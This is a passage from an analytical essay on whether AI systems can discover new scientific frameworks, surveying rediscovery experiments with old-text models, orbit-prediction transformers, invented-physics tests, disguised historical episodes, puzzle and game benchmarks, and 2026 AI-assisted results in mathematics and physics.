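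A success is clear evidence of leaving a frame only when the system did not already have the answer. Language models train on accounts of nearly every scientific revolution, so a model that derives special relativity today may be repeating what it read. Experimenters try to prevent this by training models on text that predates a discovery, inventing new physics, or disguising historical episodes.

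### Models trained only on old text

The most detailed plan for a rediscovery experiment is the Einstein Test, from 2026. A committee of experts would choose a historical breakthrough and give the system the knowledge available before it. The system could ask for experimental data, and a team would supply whatever scientists of the period had or could have measured. The system would pass if it produced a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The committee would have to keep all later knowledge out of the data. It would also have to explain the problem without pointing to the facts that turned out to matter, which may be just as hard.

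Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, describes Demis Hassabis's proposal to give a system everything known before 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Zahavy thinks a language model could not take the step to the equivalence principle, but Einstein published that principle in 1907. A system with a 1911 cutoff could read about it and would only have to find the rest of the theory.

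Michael Hla has built models with earlier cutoffs. GPT-1900 has about 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of text written before 1900. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the Hugging Face model card for one version, Hla trained the model further on physics texts. He then rewarded it for good reasoning about observations that contradict classical physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. This version scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, but the card does not explain the scale, and it recommends a later version as the best.

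Even a high score would not amount to rediscovery, because explaining why classical physics fails is a smaller task than replacing it, and someone who knew the later physics had already selected the observations. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results and no list of the ones that mattered. Hla also trained a related model on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1905*, that text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity.

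Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford have built a larger model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing talkie* that they also raise Hassabis's question. Talkie can't be used to answer it, because there were already many books about general relativity by 1930. Experimenters could instead test it on later discoveries, such as the neutron in 1932 or nuclear fission in 1938. The builders have also shown models of this kind a few programs in Python, which dates from 1991, to see whether the models can write new ones. That tests whether a model can pick up an unfamiliar frame from examples, which is easier than inventing one.

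Leaks of later text are hard to prevent at this scale. If 99.9999% of Talkie's text came from before 1931, the rest would still amount to 260,000 tokens, or about two books. The chat version was exposed to the present more directly, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers during training and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in its practice conversations. The builders acknowledge that such training makes its behaviour anachronistic, and a smaller version wrote listicles after it.

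Old text is also scarce. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as GPT-1900 received. If GPT-1900 fails to find relativity, it may be because the model is weak at everything. Rediscovery experiments therefore involve a trade-off, because the strongest models have the most contaminated training data.

### Orbits without gravity

In a simulation, the experimenter controls everything the model receives. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on nothing but orbits. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets and their suns as sequences of tokens. The model learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, even in solar systems that were new to it. Kepler could predict orbits too, using ellipses.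 Newton went further and explained the ellipses by a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

To find out whether the model had taken the same step, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict forces. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the correct forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

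F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't contain the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Models that nearly always chose legal moves often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such models rely on rules of thumb that work for one task and fail on others.

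The orbit experiment shows that a model can predict well without finding the law behind its data. It is weaker evidence that a transformer can't find the law. The original training rewarded only correct positions, so it didn't push the model to represent forces unless they were needed to predict positions. The test also depended on the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from an orbit. A heavy planet and a light one can follow the same path around a sun, but the force on the heavy one is greater. That may explain part of the error, but it doesn't explain the formulas that leave out distance.

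*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reached a different result by changing how the transformer learns. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated the bins as separate tokens, so their network had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. In the later work, the transformer predicted positions as continuous numbers and trained on slightly noisy input to keep small errors from building up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. It learned Newtonian forces only when the researchers also restricted it to the most recent positions.

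A standard approximation suggests why the restriction helps. Over a short time Δ, a planet with position x and acceleration a obeys

x(t + Δ) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δ) + aΔ².

A model that sees a long record of a planet's positions can fit an ellipse and continue it, but a model that sees only the last two has to work out the planet's acceleration, which is the force on the planet divided by its mass.

People chose these changes knowing what they hoped the model would find. But the assumptions of smoothness, tolerance of noise and dependence on the recent past hold across much of physics, and none of them contains the inverse-square law. The network received only positions as input and came to represent something like a force. This counts against the claim that a system cannot form a concept its symbols don't already express, although human researchers had to identify the force inside the network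 and write it down as a law.

### Physics that nobody has written about

Zhang dealt with leaks by inventing laws of nature. In the simplest of three worlds, a push produces speed rather than acceleration, so F = mv replaces F = ma. Zhang gave the models twelve observations in everyday language, but never the formula. One observation was that a block moves at full pace the instant a steady pull begins. The models had to find rules that explained all the observations, without using words such as "velocity", "mass" or "friction". In further stages, they rewrote the rules so that someone else could apply them, predicted the results of new experiments, and reviewed their own work. Each stage ran in a fresh session that received only the earlier answers.

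The second world was Aristotle's, in which heavier bodies fall faster and smoke rises by its nature. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second, including a pendulum's swing, the temperature of a cup and the size of an orbit. A trial passed only if the rules, the rewriting and all the predictions were right. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be well organised.

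| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Some of the failures were less serious than others. In the first world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five trials, but failed three because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. Gemini failed four times because it went back to F = ma.

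Decay World showed how familiar physics can interfere with predictions. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right, and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. The models had most often assumed that the decaying quantity was energy. A spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, so if the energy fell by 1% per second, the swing would fall by only about 0.5%. A swing of 10 cm would then measure 6.1 cm after 100 seconds, but the observations the models received gave 3.7 cm.

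The passes in the F = mv world matter more for Schlereth's claim than the failures in Decay World. The models set aside a rule that appears throughout their training data and found a different one that fitted the evidence. The change of frame was modest, because the observations made the new rule nearly explicit and the instructions asked for new rules. F = mv also resembles the motion of an object through honey, which physics textbooks cover. In Decay World, a short program that fits exponential curves could find the common rate of 1%, so the models' score of zero is not evidence of a limit on algorithms in general.

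People have similar trouble. Since the 1980s, physics education researchers have found that many students still think a moving object needs a constant push after taking a course on Newton's mechanics.

The models were worse at noticing their mistakes. In 22 of the 30 trials with an error in the first three stages, the model reported no errors in its review. This is a weakness for any system that has to detect when its frame has failed. However, Zhang worked alone and used judges from the Claude and GPT families, both of which were also being tested. A person settled disagreements only in rounds where the judges differed on more than 25% of the outputs.

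### Disguised history

Researchers can also disguise real discoveries. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the vocabulary of their field. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much the disguise can matter. The language model gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters, had to identify which of two theories was a reinterpretation, meaning a theory that makes the same predictions with less structure. It answered each question twelve times under each of three conditions: with the real names, with the names replaced, and with the names replaced and the statistics withheld. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

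| Episode | Named | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity and Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals and twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy and grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two constructed controls | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* interprets this as a sign that the model was recalling the episodes rather than judging them. Recall doesn't explain the results on the two controls, though. The researchers constructed them, so the model can't have read their history, yet it did far better on them when given the names. The names may have given away the answer. The 60 trials in each condition also come from only five questions, too few to support a general conclusion.

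The model still recognised relativity in disguise because the factor 1/√(1 − v²) is distinctive whatever letters it uses. Removing technical vocabulary is therefore not enough to hide a famous discovery. Excluding relativity, the model was right in 17 of 48 disguised trials. This is a poor result, but the model was a small one from 2025.

Choosing between two theories is also easier than inventing one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* includes programs that revise a physical description themselves. One compares what goes into a process with what comes out. If the difference is too large to be noise, it proposes an unseen carrier for the missing amount. In a simulation with a hidden charge of 1.200 per event, it inferred 1.192. Wolfgang Pauli reasoned similarly in 1930, when he proposed the particle now called the neutrino to account for energy missing from radioactive decays.

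The program adds a symbol for something its measurements do not include. Schlereth could object that programmers supplied the procedure for adding it, but that objection fails for the same reason it failed with Turing's growing series of theories.

The method has practical limits. It accounted for only two of the eight new concepts the researchers examined from the history of the Standard Model of particle physics. Four of the others did not start from a measurement. Physicists introduced the charm quark, for example, so that certain effects would cancel in the theory, and found the particle later. To take such a step, a program would need a theory in which it could prove theorems. The researchers also examined fourteen automated discovery systems and found none whose published method replaces a working theory with an equivalent but simpler one.

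The same experiments show why it is hard to judge a new description automatically. One common test accepts a simplified description if its future states can be predicted from its current one. A description that turns every state into zero meets this condition, because zero stays zero, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A second test, which checks whether the description preserves certain measurable quantities, rejected it every time. But someone has to choose those quantities beforehand, and a new frame may change which quantities are worth measuring.

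### Puzzles and games

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), the Apple study that Schlereth cites, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on increasingly hard versions of four puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as n grew. Near that point, they began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method hardly helped.

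The scoring explains part of the collapse, because a single wrong move fails the puzzle. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, regardless of the number of disks, will solve five disks in 73% of attempts and ten disks in about 0.003%.

Alex Lawsen raised other objections in a reply he wrote with an AI model. The longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three can't take six or more pairs across under the rules. Models could write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi when he asked for one instead of a list of every move. But his objections do not explain all the failures. A list of 1,023 moves fits within the limit, and the models also failed on small river puzzles that do have solutions.

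None of this supports Schlereth's argument. The Tower of Hanoi has a fixed set of symbols, fixed rules and no heavy tails, and a program of a few lines solves it for any number of disks. When a language model fails at a task that a simple algorithm can do, the failure can't be evidence of a limit on algorithms.

Faulty tests can also make models look worse than they are. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that researchers at Yale University and elsewhere reviewed 250 physics answers that graders had marked wrong and found that only 12 contained a physics error by the model. On one benchmark, CritPt, a leading model had scored about 32%. After the researchers removed the flawed problems, it solved 94.4% of the remaining 54 within four attempts. The two scores are not directly comparable because they cover different sets of problems.

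ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from March 2026, comes closer to testing a change of frame. Its small games come without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, while the best AI system at first scored 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the newer GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models.

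These scores come from the benchmark's organiser, not OpenAI. They are good evidence that an algorithm can discover unfamiliar rules and work out an unstated goal. The games still have a fixed screen and fixed controls, and their designers relied on familiar ideas such as objects and movement. A player has to find a new combination of these ideas, which is much less demanding than forming a new conception of time.

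### Mathematics and physics in 2026

Mathematics offers the most reliable checks. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems solved nine problems posed by Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years. The proof checker Lean verified the proofs. Nine outside mathematicians helped verify OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, according to Zhang.

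Other reports are less certain. According to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), the AI model Fable 5.2 helped prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, in mid-November. The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Bigganchinta, a Bengali-language science magazine, says that AI has helped solve it, but Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) calls this only a claim. Press reports can't settle whether a proof is valid, so a reported proof should be treated as a claim until independent mathematicians or a proof checker have confirmed it.

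In all these cases, people had already stated the problem and the standard for a solution. A proof that follows from accepted axioms does not change the axioms, so these results show very strong search within a frame. That search can still produce new concepts. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that human players did not have. As 72news.ru recounts, she checked that a weaker network could learn them, then taught them to grandmasters through example positions. The grandmasters got better at solving the puzzles, and their comments suggested they partly understood the ideas. AlphaZero developed these concepts from the fixed rules of chess, which is hard to reconcile with semantic closure.

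In physics, people still usually choose the question. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems. In some cases where its solutions differed from the experts', the experts rechecked their work and found mistakes. But the physicist Suvrat Raju says that current models lack the "scientific taste" to pick a question worth studying. Commenting on a particle-physics paper, Anthropic (2026) similarly says that researchers identified the problem and a model found a simpler formula hidden in long expressions.

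The most ambitious example is a preprint on quantum gravity that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published on 25 November after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+, the 83-page paper claims to give finite answers where such calculations normally give infinite ones, and to recover Einstein's equations at low energies. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he attributed to the AI, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Even a consistent theory would not be enough because, according to Science 2.0, physicists already have several candidates and lack the experiments to choose between them.

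| Result | Independent check | What the AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | The benchmark's organiser | Rules and goals of unfamiliar games |
| Nine Erdős problems | Proof checker | Solutions to stated problems |
| Unit distance conjecture | Outside mathematicians | Counterexample to a stated conjecture |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Press reports only | Help with a proof of a stated conjecture |
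| Riemann hypothesis | Press reports only | Claimed proof of a stated conjecture |
| Quantum gravity preprint | None; physicists dispute it | Help with a proposed theory |

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks. They give AI examples of the first two but put only a question mark for frameworks, where the human examples include calculus. They think AI research has contributed to this gap, because its best-known successes in science are on problems, such as predicting the weather or protein shapes, that reward accurate prediction over simple theories.

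The question mark fairly summarizes the public record, but it is weak evidence for an impossibility theorem. Very few people have created a framework of this kind, and their work spans more than three centuries, while language models have been doing research-level physics for only a few years. The comparison is also too demanding if AGI means human-level performance, because almost no one has ever met that standard.
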